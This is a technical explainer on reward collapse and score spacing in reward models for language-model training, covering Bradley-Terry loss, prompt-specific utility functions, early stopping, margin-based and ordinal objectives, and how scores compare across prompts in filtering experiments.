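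Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and then the choice of U doesn't affect the scores, as long as U is increasing. The sum has a single term, U(r₁ − r₂), which is largest when the gap is as wide as possible, so the scores are 1 and 0. The gap between two stories is then the same as the gap between a correct answer (Wellington) and a wrong one (Auckland), even if readers barely preferred one story to the other.

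### Why many responses end up with the top or bottom score

The ties at the ends are more noticeable in longer rankings. For nine responses, the most that annotators ranked at once for InstructGPT, the log-sigmoid of z gives scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.98, 0.50, 0.02, 0, 0 and 0. Four responses score at or near 1 and four at or near 0, with one in the middle.

If the slope of U at a gap of zero is finite, a fixed share of the responses gets exactly the highest score and a fixed share gets exactly the lowest, even when there are very many responses (Song and colleagues, Theorem 4).

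The same balance as before applies to a response near the top of a long ranking, with a share t of the others above it and a share 1 − t below. Raising its score widens its gap to each response below, which raises the training objective at a rate of at least the slope of U at 1. It also narrows the gap to each response above, which lowers the objective at a rate of at most the slope of U at 0. If t is small enough, the gains outweigh the losses, so the score rises until it hits the limit of 1. For the log-sigmoid of z, this holds whenever t is below 0.27 / (0.50 + 0.27), or about 35%. At least 35% of the responses therefore score exactly 1, and by symmetry at least 35% score exactly 0.

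The same calculation guarantees only about 3.5% at each end for the log-sigmoid of 4z. It guarantees nothing for −1/z, because that function's slope is infinite at zero and no two responses can share a score.

Nine mediocre responses would produce the same pile-up of scores as nine brilliant ones, so a developer who saw a third of all scores at the maximum couldn't conclude that a third of the responses were excellent.

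### The experiment with StackExchange questions

Song and colleagues also trained a real reward model until it collapsed. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The training data were 128 prompts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, with five ranked responses to each, and training ran for ten epochs (passes through the data). When they used the same utility U for every prompt, the score distributions of different prompts converged. They report that prompt-aware training, in which U changes with the type of prompt, reduced this effect considerably.

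The set-up is close to the conditions that the theorem assumes. Each ranking of five responses gives ten pairs, so the training set had 1,280 pairs, and the model had about a million parameters for each one. The model was also trained on every ranking ten times. A model that large can memorise so few rankings. Developers usually train on far more data, such as the roughly 109,000 pairs used for RightDiff, and for far fewer epochs. The experiment is good evidence that collapse happens in language models as well as in theory, but weak evidence about how often it happens in reward models that people use.

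### When scores have no upper limit

The theorem requires a limit on the scores, and the standard scalar reward model has none. Without a limit, widening the gap between a pair's two scores always lowers the loss on that pair, though the reduction can be small (from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10). The two scores therefore keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

The gap grows slowly because the force that widens it shrinks almost as fast as the loss does. Once the gap is large, doubling the amount of training adds only about 0.7 to it. If the model could adjust every score independently, all pairs would start with the same gap and it would grow at the same rate, so every pair would have the same gap at any given moment. Removing the limit would then only replace a fixed common gap with a growing one, which is no more informative. In a real network, the gaps grow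 at different speeds because adjusting the score of one response also changes the scores of similar ones. Some differences between prompts can therefore survive, although they partly reflect how easy a pair is to learn.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much damage a single comparison can do. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response has a 73% chance of winning each comparison.

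The 1,000 comparisons give a fitted gap that is usually within about 0.14 of the true value of 1. The single comparison gives an infinite gap, with a 73% chance that the model puts the first response above the third and a 27% chance of the reverse. In the reverse case, reinforcement learning would steer a language model towards a response whose true score is 0.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a more general version. For any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which the fully trained scores have at least a 9% chance of doing arbitrarily badly on new comparisons. The proof relies on very uneven data, in which annotators compare one pair almost every time and another about once. Preference data for language models is less uneven, but mostly because nearly every pair has a single label, like the rarely compared pair in the proof.

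### What repeated labels add

Both results assume that each ranking is certain. When several annotators judge the same pair and disagree, the score gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss is finite and depends on how they split, provided the allowed range of scores is wide enough. A 95 to 5 split over two factual answers gives a gap of 2.9, compared with 0.4 for a 60 to 40 split over two stories. So the ranking loss gives every prompt the same spread when the data records each pair as a certain win for one response, but it can give different spreads when the data includes the disagreement.

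Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious and annotators voted independently, about 84% of them would have chosen the more popular response in each pair. A finite score gap of 1.6 matches that percentage. In reality, some pairs are surely near 50% and others near 100%.

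Collecting ten labels for every pair would cost ten times as much. Unanimous pairs would still have no finite gap, though this does less harm, since the gap for a clear fact should be wide. Most developers rely on a cheaper substitute, which is to have the model learn from votes across many similar pairs. For example, the data might contain 100 different pairs of stories where only one story in each pair ends with a twist, and that story wins 60 times. If the model treats these pairs as alike, it will fit a gap of about 0.4 in favour of the twist, just as if 100 people had voted on one pair. If it memorises each pair, it will push 60 of the gaps up and 40 down, and lose the information about how divided readers are. The outcome depends largely on how long the model trains on the same labels.

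### Stopping early

On the first pass through the data, the model has not yet trained on the label it is predicting, so it can predict it only from what similar pairs have in common. On later passes, it can start to reproduce individual labels. Stopping after one pass, or epoch, therefore guards against collapse as well as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

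InstructGPT's developers found that the model could overfit within a single epoch. With nine ranked responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so when the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the model adjusted to the same response up to eight times in one pass. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. As Lambert explains, averaging the loss over those pairs also stops prompts with many responses from dominating training. Grouping the pairs doesn't change the maximum in Theorem 1, since the sum for each prompt stays the same, but it keeps the model further from that maximum.

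Zhu and colleagues explain why a short training run works in their simple setting. If all responses start with equal scores, one training step creates a gap between two responses proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses), so a response with few comparisons can move only a little. Suppose that, in their example with three responses, the third wins its only comparison by luck. The first response has about 731 wins and 270 losses, a net total of 461, while the third has a net total of 1. After one step the first response is far ahead, as it should be, but after unlimited training the third would be infinitely far ahead.

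They also tested real reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. They generated the labels with a six-billion-parameter reward model so that they had a known truth to compare with. With the standard loss, the error on new pairs began to rise after one or two epochs.

Their remedy is to soften the labels during training. After each epoch, they replace every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's predicted probability. If a pair has been compared many times, the scores move faster than the labels, and the gap between the scores approaches the true gap. If it has been compared only a few times, the labels drift towards 50% before the scores have moved much, so the gap stays near zero. In their experiments, the error on new pairs kept falling for as long as they trained.

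The method still depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores and labels both stop changing only when the label is 50% and the gap is zero. With unlimited training, every response would get the same score, which would also erase the differences between prompts. The method works because the labels change slowly enough to leave a long period in which the well-supported gaps are about right.

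Training can also penalize large score gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preferences that converge to 100% as a common failure of Bradley-Terry models. It adds a penalty that grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty, so the gap that minimizes the loss is finite. The strength of the penalty also depends on a confidence value that the model learns. If the penalty depended only on the gap, every pair with a certain preference would get the same finite gap, and the common spread would return.

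Training for one epoch remains common. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its scalar reward models for one epoch, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry models overfit beyond that. It trains its generative reward models for three. But Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help. They trained reward models from many combinations of base model and preference data and kept the best one for each. Eight of the 18 they kept had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also did well when used for reinforcement learning.

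The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues measured the loss, whereas five of the six domains in RewardBench 2 measure only the order of the scores. Suppose a model orders 75% of new pairs correctly. Its average loss on those pairs is 0.63 if every gap is 2, and 2.50 if every gap is 10. Extra training can therefore raise the loss on new data by widening the gaps, while the order stays the same or improves.

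A high accuracy score can't rule out reward collapse, because a fully collapsed model fits every ranking in its training data perfectly, apart from any ties at the ends. The Ties domain would be more revealing because it also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Two epochs of training is also still far fewer than ten.

### Evidence from larger reward models

No published study appears to have measured reward collapse directly in a large reward model trained in the usual way. The closest evidence comes from *InfAlign* (2024), which generated 100 responses to each of ten test prompts, scored them with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted each score against its rank. Evenly spread scores would form a straight diagonal line. For most prompts the points departed from this line, by amounts that varied between prompts.

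If the model had collapsed completely on these prompts, the ten curves would have had the same shape. But the prompts came from outside the training data, and Theorem 1 applies only to prompts whose rankings the model has already fitted, so it doesn't predict how a collapsed model scores new responses. This matters for reinforcement learning, where nearly all the responses are new. A model that gives every training prompt the same spread could give new prompts varied spreads, or it could give them that same spread too. Ten prompts from one reward model aren't enough to show which is more typical.

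*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses "reward collapse" for a different failure, which occurs in language models trained to reason more briefly. In that sense, a training run has collapsed when the model's reasoning becomes very short, for instance under 500 tokens (word fragments) on a set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. This describes the language model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence about whether a reward model gives every prompt the same spread of scores.

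## Can a training objective that depends on the prompt prevent this?

Reward collapse comes from training every prompt with the same utility function U, so Song and colleagues propose choosing a function U_x to suit each prompt x. In a small artificial experiment, this produced different spreads of scores for closed-ended and open-ended prompts. But the developer sets each spread in advance by choosing the function, so a wide gap between two stories' scores doesn't show how much better one story is. Several newer objectives are meant to learn the size of the gaps from data instead.

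### A different function for each type of prompt

For closed-ended prompts, Song and colleagues use U_x(z) = z, which gives the better half of the responses the top score and the rest the bottom score. For open-ended prompts, they use −1/z, which spreads the scores evenly. For mixed prompts, such as a request for the capital of New Zealand and some stories about it, they suggest the log-sigmoid, which gives many responses the top or bottom score and spreads the rest between them.

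A developer can also choose something in between. Song and colleagues worked out the best scores for several families of functions when the number of ranked responses is very large. For powers of z and for the logarithm, the scores follow a beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters equal to the same value a. The density at score r is proportional to (r(1 − r))^(a − 1).

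- U(z) = z^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, gives a = (1 − γ)/2.
- U(z) = log z gives a = 1/2.
- U(z) = −z^(−γ), with γ above 0 and no higher than 1, gives a = (1 + γ)/2.

When a is below 1, scores are most common near 0 and 1 and rarest in the middle. When a equals 1, as it does for −1/z, every score is equally common. The table shows the share of scores near the ends and in the middle.

| U(z) | Distribution of scores | Within 0.1 of either end | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
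|---|---|---|---|
| z | Half at 0, half at 1 | 100% | 0% |
| z^0.8 | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 81% | 4% |
| Log-sigmoid of z | 38% at 0, 38% at 1, the rest nearly even | 81% | 5% |
| log z | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| −1/z | Uniform | 20% | 20% |

All five distributions are symmetric, which is a serious limitation for closed-ended prompts. Suppose an annotator ranks four answers to the question about New Zealand's capital, and only "Wellington" is right. The scores should be 1, 0, 0 and 0, but U(z) = z gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the highest-ranked wrong answer scores as well as the right one. Another concave function wouldn't help, because Song and colleagues prove that the optimal scores are always symmetric about the middle, and symmetric scores fit only if about half the answers are right.

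Annotators could avoid this problem by marking the three wrong answers as tied. If training leaves out the pairs within the tie, only the three pairs that include "Wellington" remain, and the widest possible gap is optimal for each. The scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0 for any increasing U, so a closed-ended prompt with ties marked doesn't need its own function.

Like a fixed U, U_x also makes no difference to the many prompts that have only two ranked responses.

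### The experiment with answer length

To test the method, Song and colleagues needed prompts for which they knew the right spread of scores. They took questions with long answers from LongForm, a public dataset, and used word count as a stand-in for quality. They labelled each question at random as open-ended or closed-ended and cut its answer to eight lengths. The lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words for open-ended questions, and clustered around 30 and 60 words for closed-ended ones. They also added a sentence to every prompt, asking either for an open-ended answer or for "either a short answer or a long answer".

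They trained DeBERTa V3, a language model much smaller than those behind most reward models, on 8,192 questions and tested it on 16 others. When the function U was the same for every prompt, open-ended and closed-ended questions ended up with similar score distributions. The scores were polarised for both types with U(z) = z and even for both with U(z) = −1/z. With the log-sigmoid of 4z, the top two responses shared one score and the bottom two shared another, as the theory predicts for eight responses. When the function depended on the prompt type, the scores were more even for open-ended questions and more polarised for closed-ended ones, in both training and testing.

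The collapse theorem covers only prompts that the model has trained on, but here the common spread also carried over to the test questions, which were new to the model. A scalar reward model scores each response independently of the others, so it can reproduce a spread on a new prompt only if the prompt contains some clue to how the responses will vary. The added sentence was a perfect clue, but real users don't write such a sentence, so both the collapse and the remedy may carry over less well to real prompts.

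The experiment also provides little evidence about quality, because word count is easy to measure and undisputed, while two readers can rank the same stories differently. Song and colleagues describe their method as superior to early stopping, but the experiment compares utility functions, not stopping points. They wanted different spreads partly so that a language model trained with such a reward model would become better at judging its own uncertainty, but they leave testing this for future work.

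There is no reason to expect the method to improve the order of the scores, and it could make the order worse. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, which mostly corrects pairs in the wrong order, U(z) = z pushes equally hard on every pair. The function −1/z doesn't work when two scores are equal or in the wrong order, so Song and colleagues used −1/(z + 0.1) when the gap z is positive and a straight line with a slope of 1 otherwise. Just above a gap of zero, the slope is 100, so a pair that is barely in the right order gets a push 100 times as strong as a pair in the wrong order.

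U(z) = z also ignores how much annotators disagree. If 60% of them prefer response A, a gap of d in favour of A gives an average of 0.6d − 0.4d = 0.2d, so training widens the gap to its limit. A 51 to 49 split would also push the gap to its limit, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would fit a gap of only 0.04.

### Who decides what type a prompt is?

In the experiment, the researchers assigned the prompt types themselves. For real prompts, they suggest three ways to do this. Annotators could rate how open-ended each prompt is on a scale from −1 to 1 while they rank the responses, or a language model could do the rating instead. A program could also measure how much the responses to a prompt differ and treat prompts with varied responses as open-ended.

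The third method needs the fewest resources, but it can easily go wrong because the variety of responses depends on the model that wrote them as well as on the prompt. A weak language model may give ten different wrong answers to a hard mathematics problem that has only one right answer. Another model may write ten stories with nearly the same plot.

A wrong label does harm because the function imposes its pattern regardless of the responses. A request for a story mislabelled as a factual question gets the scores meant for a factual question. Even a correct label describes only what is typical of a type of prompt, so four stories of nearly equal quality get the same evenly spread scores as four that range from brilliant to unreadable.

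### Objectives that take the gaps from data

The next table lists several alternatives. As before, d is the winner's score minus the loser's, and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner is preferred.

| Objective | Loss | Data needed in addition to preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(d) | None |
| Adaptive margin | −ln σ(d − μ) | None if the model calculates the margin μ |
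| Weighted pairs | −m ln σ(d) | A quality level for each response, which sets the weight m |
| Ordinal ratings | −ln P(winner's rating is higher) | None, or a quality level for each response |
| Squared error | (r − g)² | A numerical rating g for each response, in place of preferences |
| Ranked comparisons | −ln P(observed order of the gaps) | A sign of how strong each preference is, such as response time |

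Margins can keep the gaps for different pairs at different sizes, even after long training. If the model could adjust each gap independently, every gap would eventually equal its margin plus a common amount that keeps growing. The gap for a pair of facts with a margin of 3 would stay 2.5 points wider than the gap for a pair of stories with a margin of 0.5. Whether the gaps are the right size depends on where the margins come from. For Llama 2, Meta took them from annotators' ratings, while two newer methods calculate them from the reward model.

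*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets a larger margin for pairs that are hard to tell apart. It compares every winner in a training batch with every loser, including those from other prompts, and gives each comparison a score that is high when the two texts are similar and the model predicts a small gap. It then uses optimal transport to match winners with losers at the lowest total score, and derives each pair's margin from the matching scores. The margin therefore measures how hard the pair is for the model, not how different the responses are in quality. Two similar stories that readers like almost equally would tend to get a large margin.

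The method needs only preference pairs, and it helps most with weak models. When Li and colleagues used it to train a two-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs, the model averaged 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for the plain Bradley-Terry loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 92.1, compared with 91.8 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Further training of an existing Skywork model raised its score from 92.5 to 94.4.

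They also tested the method in best-of-n sampling. The quality of the chosen response, as scored by a larger reward model, kept rising as n grew from 1 to 405. With several of the other losses, it levelled off or fell once n passed about 20. A language model averaged 55.7 on nine benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 56.9 after training with the Skywork reward model, and 58.6 after training with theirs.

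Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use nearly the opposite rule. Their reward model can still generate text, and the margin grows with the probability the model assigns to the winning response relative to the losing one. Pairs get a small or negative margin when the model has low confidence in the label. This method doesn't need extra labels either.

Fang and colleagues developed the method for role-play, in which a language model speaks as a fictional character. They reported a gain of 13 percentage points over Bradley-Terry in agreement with human preferences. Part of the gain came from extra training pairs that the method selected from unlabelled data. The Bradley-Terry models agreed with people only about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. The published version, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports smaller gains of 4.85% on role-play and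 2.95% on general tasks. In the 2025 version, Fang and colleagues also tried margins that GPT-4o assigned to each pair. These raised the RewardBench score from 87.4 to 88.2, while the model's own margins raised it to 90.5. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's margins lowered the score slightly.

One method widens the margin when the model is unsure and the other widens it when the model is confident, yet both improve accuracy. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a margin matches the real difference in quality. Margins may help mainly by changing which pairs the model learns most from.

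### Ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, based on how likely the language model is to write that digit. Suppose the winner has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the loser is equally likely to be a 6 or a 3. The chance that the winner's rating is higher is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The reward is the average rating, here 6.8 for the winner and 4.5 for the loser.

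With preference labels alone, this loss has much the same weakness as Bradley-Terry. The paper proves that moving some of the winner's probability to a higher rating, or some of the loser's to a lower one, never increases the loss. Training therefore pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1 for every prompt. The loss also reaches zero as soon as the two sets of ratings stop overlapping, so predicting 6 for the winner and 5 for the loser with certainty gives the same loss as predicting 9 and 1. The measured benefit is modest, as switching the same 32-billion-parameter model back to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered its benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

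If each response also has a label of good, normal or bad, the reward model can learn how far apart scores should be. Training then concentrates the probabilities for good responses on ratings 7 to 9, for normal ones on 4 to 6, and for bad ones on 1 to 3. Two good stories can get similar scores while a right and a wrong answer get very different ones, and nobody has to classify the prompt. When only one of four answers is right, the same labels would also produce the correct pattern of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with one high score and three similarly low ones.

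The gain depends on the quality of the labels. For general data, GPT-4o rated the responses and the researchers corrected its labels where they could check the answer. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes on a benchmark of prompts with checkable answers, but the average change over all four benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.7. For 31,000 role-play examples, six experts assigned the labels, and at least two had to agree. On this data, the researchers also tested a simpler way to use the labels, which multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 when both responses have the same level, by 3 when their levels are adjacent, and by 10 when one is good and the other is bad.

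| Training on role-play and general data | Quality labels | Pair accuracy | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | Yes | 75.3 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | No | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings | Yes | 75.8 | 70.2 |

The labels help both kinds of model. Weighting accounts for 1.6 points of the 3.9-point difference between the first and last rows and requires almost no change to existing training code. With long training, a weight of 10 has much the same effect as a margin of ln 10 (about 2.3).

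Experts also picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with labels mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. This tests the spacing of scores better than pair accuracy does, but it covers only the extremes, so a model could still misjudge the distance between a good story and a slightly better one.

### Numerical ratings and the strength of preferences

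If annotators give each response a numerical rating g, a reward model can learn to predict it by minimising the squared error (r − g)², where r is the model's score. This loss is smallest at r = g, so more training doesn't keep widening the gap between two responses' scores, as it does with the Bradley-Terry loss when annotators unanimously prefer one response. Ties need no special treatment, since equal ratings give equal target scores.

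Accurate ratings also rank responses well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. If every score is within 0.2 of its true value, the gap between any two scores is within 0.4 of its true value. The Bradley-Terry probability is then off by at most 0.1, because its slope is never more than a quarter. But accurate ratings are difficult to collect because they are harder to give than comparisons.

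*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signs of how strongly annotators prefer a response instead of numerical ratings. People tend to decide faster when one response is clearly better, so the researchers rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to score the two responses further apart in the faster ones. Agreement among annotators can be used the same way.

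Suppose an annotator chooses Wellington over Auckland in one second and one story over another in three seconds. If the gaps are s₁ for the capitals and s₂ for the stories, the loss is

−ln( e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) ) − ln( e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1) )

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, so the loss pushes both gaps above zero. With gaps of 3 for the capitals and 0.5 for the stories, the loss is 0.60. If we swap the gaps, it rises to 2.67. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.52 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which pair has the wider gap. With only one comparison, the new loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

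Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a direct measure of spacing. Across many pairs of items, they correlate the size of the true gap with the size of the predicted gap, ignoring which item is ahead. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distance. In simulations with known true scores and artificial response times, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley-Terry. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the information in them. The measure is hard to apply to real responses because nobody knows their true scores.

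Response times also depend on the annotator and the text. Some annotators read slowly, and two stories take longer to read than two city names. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rank comparisons only within similar groups, such as those by one annotator or those with texts of similar complexity. But if the facts are in one group and the stories in another, the loss never compares a gap between facts with a gap between stories. The reward model can learn which preferences are strongest within each group, but it gets no direct evidence that the gap between Wellington and Auckland should be wider than the gap between two good stories.

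## Can a score for one prompt be compared with a score for another?

Scores for different prompts are only partly comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another, but in tests these relative levels carry some information about quality, mixed with bias.

### What a prompt offset changes

A prompt offset c(x) cancels out of the gap between the scores of any two responses A and B to a prompt x:

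(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss or the ranking within that prompt, but it can change which responses a filter keeps when it compares scores across prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand and another asks for a story. "Wellington" scores 3 and "Auckland" scores 1, while a good story scores 2 and a poor one scores 0. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring responses keeps "Wellington" and the good story. If we add 4 to both stories' scores, it keeps the two stories instead.

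Offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling or a comparison of two language models' average scores on the same prompts. They do matter when a developer keeps the top fraction of responses pooled from many prompts, or accepts every response above a single threshold.

### Scores cluster by prompt

*Poolwise* measures how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. The share would be 100% if all responses to a prompt got the same score, and about zero if their scores were no more alike than those of responses to different prompts. On HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot responses with human ratings of helpfulness, the share is between 34% and 64% for six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. For the human ratings it is −1%, which is within the margin of error of zero.

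On the older HelpSteer dataset, the human share is 26%, while the shares for 18 reward models and LLM judges are between 45% and 65%. The two datasets have different responses, raters and rating procedures, so we can't tell from this study why the human shares differ. Part of the reason may be that HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which could have led them to grade the responses relative to each other.

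The Bradley-Terry loss can't be the only cause of the clustering. Three of the six reward models learned from numerical ratings, and two Claude models used as judges have shares of 46% and 50% on HelpSteer2. Some of the clustering probably comes from the responses themselves, since answers to one prompt tend to share a topic and a format. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same short instruction, the scores still clustered strongly by original prompt. Differences in length explained little of this clustering.

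### Subtracting each prompt's average

If the differences in score level between prompts were only noise, removing them should improve a filter. The researchers tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For every prompt, two small language models wrote 12 more responses. The researchers then subtracted the reward model's average score for these 12 from the score of each rated response. This procedure, called reference centering, keeps the ranking within every prompt.

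They then kept the top 30% of the pool, or 454 responses, with and without centering. Human ratings ran from 0 to 4.

| Reward model | Share of kept responses replaced | Average rating of those added | Average rating of those removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
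| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

Without centering, the kept responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a perfect one. Centering therefore removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over chance. The losses appeared whether the filter kept 10% of the pool or 70%.

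Centering also made results worse on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether responses follow exact instructions. The share of kept responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, the quality of the kept set fell for five of the six models, by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The uncentered scores are far from ideal, though. If the filter kept each model's ranking within every prompt but took the best possible number of responses from each prompt, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06 points. These figures somewhat overstate what a better reward model could gain, because only one annotator rated each response and a perfect selection would favor responses that the annotator mistakenly rated too high. Even so, a reward model's main weakness in filtering seems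 to be comparing responses to different prompts.

### Why a free offset can carry information

The loss doesn't push each prompt's offset towards a correct value, but the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from preference pairs to deduct two points for an invented fact, it will make the same deduction when every response to a prompt contains one. All the scores for that prompt will then be low, as they should be, even though no training pair compared responses to different prompts.

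Nothing corrects a misleading offset, however. A network that happens to score all responses to long prompts lower pays no penalty for it.

*Poolwise* gives evidence of both. Across HelpSteer prompts, the average score for a prompt correlates at 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating. Some of that agreement arises because both averages cover the same four responses. When the researchers took the two averages from different responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between human ratings of different responses.

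Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction reduced the correlation from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful part of the level depends mostly on the prompt. The scores still clustered, which means much of the clustering comes from something other than the prompt.

Scores are also biased against longer prompts. When the researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 models they tested scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the halves.

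Centering removes the information along with the bias. The losses in the table come from HelpSteer, where human ratings vary by prompt. They may be smaller on data like HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly vary by prompt.

### Training on the right level

A squared-error loss can teach a reward model the correct level. If a prompt has several responses with scores rᵢ and human ratings hᵢ, and eᵢ = rᵢ − hᵢ is the error on each, then

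average of eᵢ² = average of (eᵢ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

where a bar marks an average over the responses. The first term on the right measures errors in the gaps within the prompt. The second measures the error in the prompt's level, and it is the only one that an offset changes.

The researchers trained small reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways. One version used the full loss, another used average ratings shuffled among prompts, and the last left out the second term. They ran each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters:

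| Target for the prompt's level | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Average rating of another prompt | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The model with no target for the level was the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt but selected the lowest-rated set, so a developer who chose a filter by that accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. The model trained on correct averages selected a better set than either alternative in all five runs, and the same happened with 600 million parameters.

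In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the researchers compared the full squared-error loss with Bradley-Terry, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model for each. Within-prompt accuracy was similar, at 68.1% for squared error and 66.8% for Bradley-Terry, but the responses the models selected averaged 3.22 and 3.04, respectively. Numerical ratings may therefore be worth their extra cost when a developer plans to filter across prompts.

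The training experiments were limited to small models, and the versions with shuffled or missing averages reused settings that the researchers had tuned for the version with correct averages. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the researchers lost the weights of two sets of models after scoring. Retrained versions gave the same order of results but agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of pairs.

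It is also unclear how much a language model benefits from training on better-filtered data. The researchers trained one model on responses selected with centered scores and another on responses selected with raw scores. Neither was clearly better than the other, or than the model before training.

### Good overall agreement with poor choices

The reverse failure is also possible. A judge might give 90 out of 100 to every answer about capital cities and 40 to every attempt at a hard proof. If most of the capitals are right and most of the proofs are wrong, its scores will correlate well with quality overall, but it can't pick the better of two proofs.

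Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates a judge's agreement with reference scores across prompts from its agreement within each prompt. Each score is the prompt's average plus the response's deviation from that average. The within-prompt correlation uses only the deviations, comparing those in the judge's scores with those in the reference scores.

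The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100. Its overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but within prompts it was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore breaks down as

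√(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

where 0.53 is the correlation between the prompts' averages that these figures imply. Only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves by picking the response it scores highest. If random choice gives an average quality of 0.74 and perfect choice gives 0.90, a recovery of 21% means an average of about 0.77.

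| Judge | Reference | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Scores supplied with the data | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Scores supplied with the data | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | Scores supplied with the data | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2's scores | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |

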